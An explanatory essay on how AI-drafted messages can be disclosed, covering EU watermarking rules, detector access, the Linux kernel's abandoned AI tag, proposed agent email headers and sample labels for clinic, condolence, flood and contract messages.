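The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that OpenAI decided not to release an earlier watermark. The company worried about false accusations across large volumes of text and about the effect on non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. A watermark might correctly identify their use of AI and still expose them to unfair treatment.

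### What Article 50(2) requires for text

The provider must add the watermark, so the doctor or manager who sends a message doesn't have to. The watermark must be effective, reliable, robust and able to work with other systems, as far as technically feasible. According to *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, an article by the law firm Bristows, systems launched since 2 August 2026 have had to comply from the start, and those already on the market had until 2 December.

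Article 50(2) doesn't apply where AI only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input. EU guidance counts grammar correction, minor polishing and translation among these exceptions. Summaries need a mark, as does rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. A chatbot that only fixes the commas in an art teacher's blunt note to parents therefore doesn't have to mark it, but one that turns the note into a warm one probably does.

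Watermarks don't follow these legal lines exactly. Claude marks its translations because it chooses every word in them, even though the guidance would let Anthropic leave them unmarked. Grammar corrections usually add too few of Claude's words for a detector to find a watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices that use Claude just to clean up or translate a human draft could end up with an AI signature in the text. This is true of translations, but for a clean-up it depends on how much Claude rewrites.

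The Code of Practice by Bontcheva and colleagues normally requires two kinds of mark, a watermark and signed metadata (a cryptographically signed note attached to a file). Free-form text, meaning plain characters with no file around them, can't carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark for it. Free-form text includes a draft copied from a chat window and pasted into an email.

The code exempts "very short text", which for now means anything under 200 tokens. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this figure because current methods reach a basic level of reliability at about that length, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. Schneier (2024) gave the same figure for Google's system two years earlier in *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text*.

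Providers may also keep a searchable log of what their systems have written, though not as a substitute for the watermark. A log could identify a 55-word reply that is far too short for a watermark test. But an AI company would then hold word-for-word copies of messages to patients, so the code limits logging to the output and gives users control over how long the provider keeps it.

### Message length and the 200-token limit

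Two hundred tokens is about 150 words, and many of the messages people worry about are shorter. The clinicians' replies in the Dartmouth sample averaged about 75 tokens. Message A has 120 words, or about 160 tokens, so the code doesn't require its provider to watermark it. Some providers will do so anyway. Anthropic watermarks all text from supported models, but a detector may not find the watermark in so short a reply.

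Some longer AI drafts exceed the limit. The GPT-4 drafts that Boston oncologists edited still averaged about 213 tokens, and Vanderbilt's email after the Michigan State shooting had close to 400. OpenAI's current detector would probably find a watermark in an email as long as Vanderbilt's if nobody had reworded it.

Because of this limit, a clinic that keeps its drafts short so that doctors can check them, as with message A, will send replies that nobody can test for a watermark. That is no reason to prefer long drafts, since catching a wrong dose matters more to the patient than proving that software drafted the reply.

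### Who can run the test

Patients, employees and most other recipients can't test a message for these watermarks. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that most people can't check text for Claude's mark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational bodies, and for selected businesses that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI considers applications for access from researchers and expert organisations case by case. Both companies let the public check certain files, such as images, but not text.

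The Code of Practice generally requires detection tools to be free and open to people who may see the content, but it allows providers to restrict tests for watermarks in free-form text because the results can mislead. Providers must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, and the restriction is supposed to end once more reliable methods become standard.

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) explain in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that most providers also keep their detectors private for security, because a public one could help people disguise AI text or forge a provider's watermark. They propose using two keys and releasing only one. Anybody could run the public test, and the provider could use the private key to catch most of the forgeries that passed it. This looks like a reasonable compromise, although the researchers tested it only on their own systems.

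Someone with access to detectors also has to know which one to use. Each provider has its own key, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector doesn't rule out ChatGPT. Running several detectors makes false accusations more likely. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written messages, nearly 5% of those messages will be flagged at least once.

Signatories of the code must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can agree on a common way to send queries to the right detector, add a publicly readable signpost that identifies that detector, build a shared detector, or use an equivalent method. A signpost would avoid most of the unnecessary tests. None of these options would require providers to let a patient see the result.

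Senders who don't disclose AI use should still take the restricted detectors into account. A journalist with access to Claude's detector could test a long public notice like message C and report that AI was probably involved.

### Detectors that judge style

Commercial detectors such as Pangram, which don't have the providers' keys, look for habits that are common in AI writing, such as the pattern "this isn't X, it's Y" or, by Anthropic's account, frequent use of the word "quietly". This lets them test text from any model, including those with no watermark, and anybody can use them without the provider's permission.

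Style-based detectors can mistake a person's writing for a model's because people can have the same habits. The SynthID-Text paper warns that these detectors perform inconsistently, do badly on kinds of text they weren't trained on, and may wrongly flag some groups more often, including non-native speakers. Developers also have to keep retraining them, and the differences between human and AI writing that they rely on may shrink as models improve. Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that methods which work without a mark weren't yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements.

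False positives from a watermark test are mostly due to chance, but a style detector can repeatedly flag the same person because of how they normally write. If a doctor naturally writes in neat, polite paragraphs, running the detector on more of her messages may only make the mistake look more credible. An employer shouldn't use either test as its only evidence against somebody, but the style test is the worse choice.

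### What a positive result leaves open

If a verified researcher runs message A through Claude's detector and gets a strong positive result, Claude was probably involved at some point. But Anthropic acknowledges that the test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. For example, a nurse might have written the whole reply in Spanish and had Claude translate it, which would leave a full-strength watermark on advice that was entirely hers.

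The result wouldn't identify the sender either. The watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation, and it stays with the text when someone copies it. If a patient quotes the clinic's AI-drafted reply at the bottom of her own email, a detector could flag the email even though she wrote her part herself. For message D, the agent's contract email, a positive result might link the text to a particular company's model, but not to the business supposedly making the offer.

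A negative result is even weaker evidence. The message may be too short for the test to detect a watermark, someone may have reworded it, or the model that wrote it may use a different watermark or none. A clinic therefore can't use a negative result to prove that its doctors write their own replies.

A watermark test cannot establish whether anyone reviewed the message. A strong watermark suggests only that the draft was lightly edited. The amount of editing is a poor guide to how carefully someone reviewed a message, whether it is inferred from a watermark or recorded in a clinic's own logs.

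## Choosing the signals to attach

At best, a watermark shows that a particular company's model probably helped with a message. For recipients to learn who reviewed the message and who is responsible for it, the sender has to tell them another way. The available signals differ mainly in who can verify them.

| Signal | What it can tell the recipient | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible line | What the AI did, what a human checked, whom to contact | The recipient can ask the named person; only the sender's organisation has the logs |
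| Structured record | Drafting, review and responsibility, separately | The organisation, and any auditor or regulator with access |
| Email header | That an agent sent the message, and who is responsible for it | The receiving server can check which domain made the claim |
| Signed metadata on an attachment | Which AI system produced or altered the file | Anyone with a suitable checking tool, until somebody strips the metadata |
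| An agent's own statement | That a machine is writing, and for whom | The recipient, by contacting that person or company separately |

None of these lets a recipient confirm alone that a human examined the text.

### A visible line

A good label briefly covers what the AI did, what the human checked and how to reach somebody. "Drafted", "translated" and "shortened" take no more space than "AI-generated" and are harder to misread.

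It also helps to say what the reviewer checked. "Dr Osei checked the dose against your record" is specific enough that it can turn out to be false, and if the dose is wrong, the clinic knows which check to investigate. "Reviewed by a clinician" is so vague that it could still be true after almost any mistake.

Where the EU's AI Act requires a label, people must get the information clearly, no later than their first exposure to the content, and in a form that meets accessibility rules (Article 50(5)). Pale grey text under a long notice would be hard to defend. The Code of Practice by Bontcheva and colleagues includes a public EU icon, but a blind reader needs text that a screen reader can read aloud.

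If the law doesn't specify where the label goes, it should go first when it ought to change how somebody reads the message. A flood notice that a competent official has checked should start with the instruction to leave, and the label can go at the bottom.

The code encourages providers to offer a button that adds a visible label as soon as the AI generates the text. That is a good time to record that AI drafted the text, but too early to say that a person reviewed it, because nobody has read it yet.

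### A record with separate fields

A structured record keeps the facts about a message apart, so that a reader can't mistake one for another. For message A, the clinic's reply about a medicine, it might contain:

- Drafted by: the records system, unprompted, at 9:02
- Reviewed by: Dr Osei, at 9:14, with the medication list open
- Changed by AI after review: no
- Sent by: Dr Osei
- Responsible: Dr Osei and the clinic

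The software can fill in the times and the drafting field itself, but only the reviewer should be able to complete the review field. An empty review field shows that the message needs a different label. The third field matters because a late AI rewrite can void an exemption.

Patients don't need all of this in every reply. The clinic can put a one-line summary in the message and keep the full record for anyone entitled to ask for it.

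A reference number that points to a record in the clinic's own system is less elegant than a cryptographically signed record sent with the text, but it is more durable because such signatures break easily. Blake, in *[PATCH] Documentation*, proposed an optional signed record of this kind for changes to the Linux kernel. Another developer rejected it because the cryptographic fingerprints would almost certainly stop matching once a maintainer applied the change. Email text has a similar problem, since mailing lists add footers and people quote, trim and paste.

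### The Linux kernel's tag and sign-off

The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, has tried separate fields. Developers email proposed changes, called patches, under their own names, and lines at the end of each patch record who did what. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* originally called for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and its model version.

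In addition to the line about AI drafting, a human had to add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify the patch under the project's legal rules. AI agents were not allowed to add this line, and the person who did had to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Other developers who had examined the patch could add a "Reviewed-by" line.

Unlike the sign-off, the AI tag has not survived. In July 2026, Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM" because naming the model was free advertising for its maker. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated that change and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags. Another developer suggested listing what the AI had done, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which would have given reviewers more information than a model name.

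Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag altogether, arguing that people didn't follow the rule consistently and that nobody had made clear what the information was for (quoted in a kernel mailing list reply by Pinchart, 2026). But in another message from the July debate, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, asked for a "signal" that somebody had used a language model so that he could review the patch accordingly.

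Too few people supplied that signal. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried the tag, or about 10%. One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors use language models. Even if only half of the changes involved AI, about four in five of those were untagged.

Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash. The maintainers agreed on 8 October 2026 to drop the tag, and by then Kroah-Hartman supported its removal too, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

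The current Linux kernel documentation no longer asks for the tag but still requires a human to review the code and sign off. Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about. They suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, so that reviewers see it but it stays out of the permanent history.

The drawback is that nobody can easily look it up later. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, objects that if serious defects appear, developers won't easily be able to tell whether AI-written code caused them. A participant in the kernel debate pointed out that Kubernetes, another large software project, requires contributors to disclose AI help.

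Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argues that contributors must understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. This is a good argument for kernel developers, because a maintainer can read a patch and judge the code. A patient usually can't judge advice about a medicine, so she has more reason to care how the advice was produced.

The tag also depended on people reporting their own AI use, and a maintainer could do little if they denied it. Vlastimil Babka, whom Stoakes (2026) quotes in the same debate, concluded that the rule was impossible to enforce. A clinic is in a better position because its records system can identify the drafts it produced and fill in that field without asking the doctor. An employer whose managers paste in text from their own chatbots has to rely on self-reporting, as the kernel does.

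The Linux kernel project has also begun using AI to review patches, with several models examining each one, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). Machine checks may well catch mistakes that people miss, but a message's record should list them in a separate field, because a recipient who reads "reviewed" will assume a person did it.

### Email headers and an agent's own statement

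Email has no standard header for AI drafting, but *Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026) proposes two header fields for messages that agents send. "Agent-of" gives the email addresses of the humans responsible for the agent. "Agent-attribution" holds a fuller description, meant only for software to read, for cases such as responsibility passing through several people. An agent that creates another agent should pass on the details of the responsible humans.

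Receiving servers that use these fields must first verify the sending domain's cryptographic signature and check that the responsible person's address belongs to the same organisation's domain. These checks make it hard for a company to blame its agent's emails on someone at another company, but it could still name one of its own employees who had never heard of the agent. Chuang and Gustafsson describe the header as "simply a claim by the sender" and leave recipients to decide how much to trust it.

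The proposal is an experimental draft by two Google employees, not an adopted standard, and it expires on 21 December 2026 unless renewed. It doesn't cover AI drafts that a person sends, so it would help with message D, the agent's contract email, but not with messages A or B.

Some companies have built their own disclosure signals. MultiMail's *Machine-Readable AI Disclosure for Every Email Your Agent Sends* describes an email service for agents that attaches an encoded header recording whether AI generated the message and who operates the agent. The recipient needs software that can decode the header. An older proposal, *AI Content Disclosure Header* (2025), covered web pages rather than email and has expired.

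Mail programs normally hide headers like these, so an agent must also identify itself in the text, as EU law generally requires. A useful statement covers what the agent is, whom it acts for, whether a person has read the message and how to reach someone who can confirm an offer. The last point matters most in a negotiation. Anybody can write "I am acting for Harrow Ltd", so a careful recipient will look up Harrow's number independently before relying on the price offered.

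### Signed metadata on attachments

Signed metadata usually follows C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Anthropic adds this metadata to supported files that Claude creates, including common image types, and offers the public a free tool for checking them. A resident who receives a flood map as an image could check whether Claude had processed it, but couldn't check the written notice beside it in the same way.

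The Code of Practice requires the metadata to record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and to have a digital signature and, where possible, a time stamp. The code also encourages providers to include the names of the system and its maker, and what the AI did to the file. It neither requires nor encourages including a reviewer's name, which the provider wouldn't know.

Taking a screenshot, converting the file or saving it again can remove signed metadata, so its absence proves very little. Signatories of the code must prohibit users from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata, but that won't prevent accidental losses.

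Metadata is most useful on attachments that people forward without the original email, such as a map or a letter. The sender should repeat any important information in words inside the file.

### What products attach by default

When Google and Microsoft brought AI drafting to Gmail and Outlook in 2023, the drafts went into emails like typed text, with no notice for the recipient, so disclosure was up to the sender. The same is true of chatbots, which can't label a draft once someone has copied it into an email.

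In patient portals, the health system decides whether to add a notice about AI drafting, so practice varies. San Diego's health system adds one, but several others using Epic's drafting tool have not. These reports date from different times, so a patient can't rely on them to know what her own clinic does today.

Experience with the kernel suggests that defaults matter more than instructions. If doctors have to remember to type a disclosure, many won't. A better default for clinical messages is for the portal to display the drafting notice outside the box where the doctor edits the reply. She can then change every word without removing the notice, and the software can ask her to confirm that she has reviewed the reply when she sends it. If she rewrites the reply from scratch, she should be able to have the notice removed, and the record should show why.

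### What a drafting assistant should and shouldn't write

When a chatbot writes "I was so sorry to hear about your father" for a manager, "I" means the manager, who decides whether to send the sentence and is responsible for it, so the chatbot isn't lying about its own feelings. This is ordinary ghostwriting, and a chatbot should do it when asked. It shouldn't add a notice about itself to the manager's email unless the employer's settings or the law require one.

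The assistant shouldn't invent the manager's memories, though. "I'll always remember him at the summer party" is a factual claim, and the employee may know that the two never met. The assistant should leave a gap and ask what the manager remembers.

If the manager asks the assistant to add "I wrote every word of this myself", the assistant should leave the sentence out and offer a true one instead, because the statement is false when the assistant writes it. The manager could still type it anyway, but leaving it out hardly inconveniences an honest manager, who can easily add it after rewriting the whole email.

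The assistant has more reason to refuse when the recipient has asked directly. Suppose the employee replies, "Did ChatGPT write this?" and the manager pastes both emails into the chatbot and asks for a convincing denial. The assistant should decline, and could offer to draft an honest answer instead. If the manager only wants help answering a false accusation, which does happen, the assistant should help. Often it can't tell which case applies, and it shouldn't assume the manager is lying.

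A draft should never include a statement that somebody has reviewed it. The kernel's rule against AI sign-offs is a good model. The software can prepare the line, but only the person who checked the draft should be able to add it. The kernel's rules also bar AI assistants that find bugs from sending anything themselves, which is a sensible default for clinical drafts too.

An agent that writes to people directly is speaking for itself when it describes what it is. If the recipient sincerely asks whether it is human, it must say that it isn't, even if the company using it would prefer otherwise.

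### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Both companies publish one set of rules for their models and another for their customers. They revise both, so a deployer should check the version that applies to its own contract.

The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It also tells Claude to be honest with the other side when negotiating for somebody, which fits message D well. But its honesty rules cover Claude's own sincere statements, which don't include a persuasive essay that a user requests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly applied their honesty principle to the assistant's own first-person voice.

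This makes ghostwriting permissible under both documents, but it leaves unclear whether the model should write a false "I wrote this myself." The user is making that statement, so the answer depends mostly on the separate rules about helping people deceive others. A specific published example about denying AI use to a recipient would settle this better than a general principle.

The companies' rules for customers differ more. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 set two conditions for consumer-facing uses in high-risk areas such as health care, law and insurance. A qualified professional had to review advice before it reached the consumer, and the organisation had to disclose its use of AI when it presented the model's output directly to consumers.

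OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Neither rule required telling the recipient that AI was used. OpenAI's terms of use separately forbade people to represent its output as human-generated when it wasn't. That clearly covers a manager who claims to have written a chatbot's email, but it's less clear that it covers one who only signs it.

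The difference matters for message A because California waives its notice once a licensed provider has read and reviewed the reply, while Anthropic's 2025 policy required both review and disclosure. A clinic could therefore comply with state law and still owe its patient a notice under its contract. It would do better to ask its software supplier whether it owes the notice than to rely on the argument that a doctor's edited reply is no longer the model's output presented directly to a consumer.

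Contract terms are hard for outsiders to enforce. The patient isn't a party to the agreement and usually doesn't know which model the clinic uses. The model maker can't see whether the doctor read the draft.

### Dividing the work

The provider should watermark the text, sign the files and train its models not to write false statements about review, because only it can do these things. It should also give deployers the means to attach labels and keep records. Its customers still have their own duties. Anthropic tells companies that build products on Claude to assess independently what Article 50 requires of them.

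The deployer chooses the label's wording and position, decides who is competent to review, and sets how many drafts each reviewer gets. It keeps the records, audits a sample of them and answers recipients' questions. It can verify that a doctor opened the draft and the medication list. It can also estimate how well its doctors catch mistakes by testing them on drafts with planted errors, but it can't verify that a particular doctor paid attention to a particular message.

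Only the named sender knows which checks took place, so the sender's part is to read the draft, claim only those checks and answer honestly if the recipient asks.

Recipients can do the least to verify a message. They can check that it came from the right domain or account, test some attachments, and call the person named. A label should make calling easy, because a call to the clinic will resolve more doubts about a dose than any technical mark.

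### Objections to labels

A label may stigmatise people who need help with writing. Someone with dyslexia, or an engineer writing in her third language, might use AI to write as clearly as a colleague can unaided, then lose trust for admitting it. The worry has some support from the Linux kernel project, where Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using AI and feared that a compulsory tag would discourage them from using it.

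This is a good reason not to require labels for help with language. If the engineer decided what to say and can vouch for the result, the recipient loses nothing by not knowing how she corrected her grammar. The argument doesn't apply to advice that the model generated and the sender can't assess.

To protect privacy, the record should leave out prompts, which could expose a patient's history or a manager's unguarded first thoughts about an employee. It should hold only what is needed to establish who drafted, checked and sent the message. Naming a nurse in every reply may also invite unwanted contact, so a role and the clinic's telephone number are sometimes enough. The proposed Agent-of header allows this by accepting a shared address in place of individual ones.

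People will stop reading labels that appear on every message. Shortening the labels helps a little, but leaving them off messages where they make no difference helps more.

Senders can also delete labels, and nothing in ordinary email can prevent that. A portal can protect a notice by keeping it out of the editable text, and can log who turns it off. But a manager who pastes a chatbot's text into an email can leave the notice out, so an employer's rule for email works only if people accept the reason for it. This is another argument for asking for few labels.

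The most serious objection is that a doctor can claim a review that never took place. Requiring her to state what she checked makes a false claim riskier, but "checked against your record" is as quick to type as "reviewed". The software could refuse to add the line if nobody had opened the record. Doctors would then learn to open the record without reading it, so the clinic would still need audits.

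A clinic that can't support a claim of review should leave it out and write only "Drafted with AI". This is less reassuring than "Drafted with AI and checked by Dr Osei", but it is better if Dr Osei hasn't checked the message.

### The case for no label on routine messages

Most workplace and clinic messages are routine. "Your appointment has moved to 3 p.m. on Tuesday" means the same whoever wrote it, and the patient relies on the clinic's calendar rather than on anyone's judgement or effort. A label would take up much of the message and might make her doubt the time. California's rule reflects this by excluding scheduling and billing messages.

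A reasonable test for including a label is whether a sensible recipient would respond differently if she knew that AI had drafted the message. She has a reason to be told if she would read more carefully, ask for a human or think differently of the sender. Otherwise, the label can be left out. The test depends on the recipient's reaction, so a manager can't justify leaving the label off an AI-written condolence by arguing that he personally wouldn't mind receiving one.

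Many people say they want to know about any AI help, and a sender who omits labels overrides that wish. A standing notice is a fair compromise. A clinic can state on its portal that software drafts some routine messages, and tell any patient who asks whether software drafted theirs. Few patients will read such a notice, so it isn't enough for clinical advice.

Even when routine messages carry no disclosure, an agent that converses with people must identify itself where the law requires it, and nobody should deny using AI when asked. The organisation should also keep its ordinary record of these messages, since a wrong appointment time can matter a great deal to someone who travels two hours for it.

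### Recommended signals for messages A to D

The names below are invented. Each sample assumes that the stated checks really took place.

| Message | Visible wording and position | Other signals | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clinic reply | First line: "Drafted with AI. Dr Osei checked this advice against your medication list. Questions? Reply here or call the clinic." | Structured record kept by the clinic; notice outside the editable text | The patient relies on the doctor's expertise and may act on the advice |
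| B: condolence email | No label. The manager writes a few sentences personally and uses AI for spelling at most | None | A label would confirm the lack of effort, and hiding it risks a worse reaction later |
| C: flood notice | Last line: "Drafted with AI. M. Lind, duty engineer, checked river levels and road closures at 14:10. Issued by the City Flood Office." | Structured record; signed metadata on any map or file | Residents need the instruction first, then the time of the check and an office to contact |
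| D: contract email | First line: "I am an AI agent acting for Harrow Ltd. No person has read this email. Please confirm any price with Ana Ruiz before relying on it." | Agent-of header if the software supports it; a log of the agent's instructions | The recipient needs to know whether anybody with authority has approved the offer |

For messages A and C, this goes further than the law requires, because proper review can remove the duty to label them. The extra line slightly reduces trust in the clinic, but it tells the patient about a check she would otherwise have to assume had happened. It is also a more definite commitment from Dr Osei than clicking "send".

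If nobody has reviewed message A, the disclosure needs entirely different wording: "AI wrote this message and no clinician has read it. To speak to a nurse, call the clinic." Putting this at the start of the message should also satisfy California's rule. If a clinic would be embarrassed to send this disclosure, it should have somebody read the draft first.

An unreviewed flood notice shouldn't go out if there is time to check it. If the city has to publish one in an emergency, the label belongs beside the headline, where residents will see it before they choose a road.

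Message B, the condolence email, is the only one for which writing a different message is better than attaching a signal. In the kernel debate, one developer half-joked about adding a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and another said he would find it useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. A condolence email doesn't need such a tag, since nobody could check it, but a sentence about the father that only the manager could have written would serve much the same purpose. If the manager has already sent the chatbot's version and the employee asks about it, the manager should admit it and apologise in person.
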